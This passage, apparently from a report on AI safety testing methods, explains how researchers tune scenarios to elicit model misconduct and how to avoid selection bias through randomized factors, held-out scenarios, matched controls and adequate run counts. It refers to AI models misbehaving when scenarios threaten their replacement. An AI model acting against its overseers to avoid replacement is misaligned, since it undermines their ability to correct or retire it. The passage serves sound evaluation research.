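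Rerunning the winning version with the threat in place would reveal this mistake, because the rate would fall to about 10% there too. But the tuning may also have found a version that really produces more misconduct, through details that work only in combination. Removing almost any of those details would lower the rate, and fresh runs would confirm the drop.

Järviniemi and colleagues took two precautions. They tested each revision on randomly chosen combinations of their twelve factors, and aimed to raise the average rate of misconduct across all of them. Some combinations included a threat and others didn't, so the revisions had no particular tendency to favour scenarios with a threat. They also chose at random which models to test, to avoid fitting the scenarios to one model and then comparing it with the rest.

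The researchers think this protects their comparisons between factors reasonably well, though they say it is hard to check how well it worked. The scenarios are still not typical, because the researchers selected them for producing misconduct, and the same factors might have different effects in ordinary use.

### Held-out scenarios and matched controls

Another safeguard is to tune on some scenarios and draw conclusions only from others. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, show why this matters even in tests that don't look for misconduct. They compared three ways of organizing a language-model agent's work on 80 tasks, using 40 for discovery and 40 for confirmation. On the discovery tasks, they chose the best method and then searched for a rule describing the types of task where its advantage was weakest. The rule could use only information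 available before a task was run, such as which tools it needed. They fixed both the method and the rule before looking at the confirmation results.

With Qwen3-8B, adding planning and checking steps raised success by 3.75 percentage points on the discovery tasks but left it unchanged on the confirmation tasks. Each method had two runs per task, so the discovery gain was only three extra successes in 80 runs. The rules about weak task types also changed when the researchers resampled the discovery tasks. With a second model, a different method came out ahead, but its advantage wasn't confirmed either. With only 40 confirmation tasks, the study could easily have missed a useful difference, so these results don't show that the methods are equally good.

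The researchers kept all runs of a task on the same side of the split. Testers of misconduct should likewise keep all runs of a scenario together, because ten more runs of a tuned scenario show only how a model behaves in that scenario. A tester could write several unrelated stories about replacement, tune the wording of the threat on half of them, and then compare misconduct rates with and without the threat on the other half.

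Held-out scenarios still can't show which part of an edit mattered, so the tester also needs a matched control, such as removing a different passage of similar length and drama. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of fresh runs, and removing the threat lowers this to 12%. If removing an argument between two colleagues instead lowers it to 14%, the threat probably has no special effect. If the rate stays at 29% without the argument, the threat is a much better explanation for the drop.

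Detecting rare misconduct requires a large held-out set. If a model misbehaves in 2% of cases, 40 independent runs have a 45% chance of showing no misconduct, and a tester needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. It is best to set the number of runs in advance, because a tester who keeps adding held-out scenarios until misconduct appears has started searching again.
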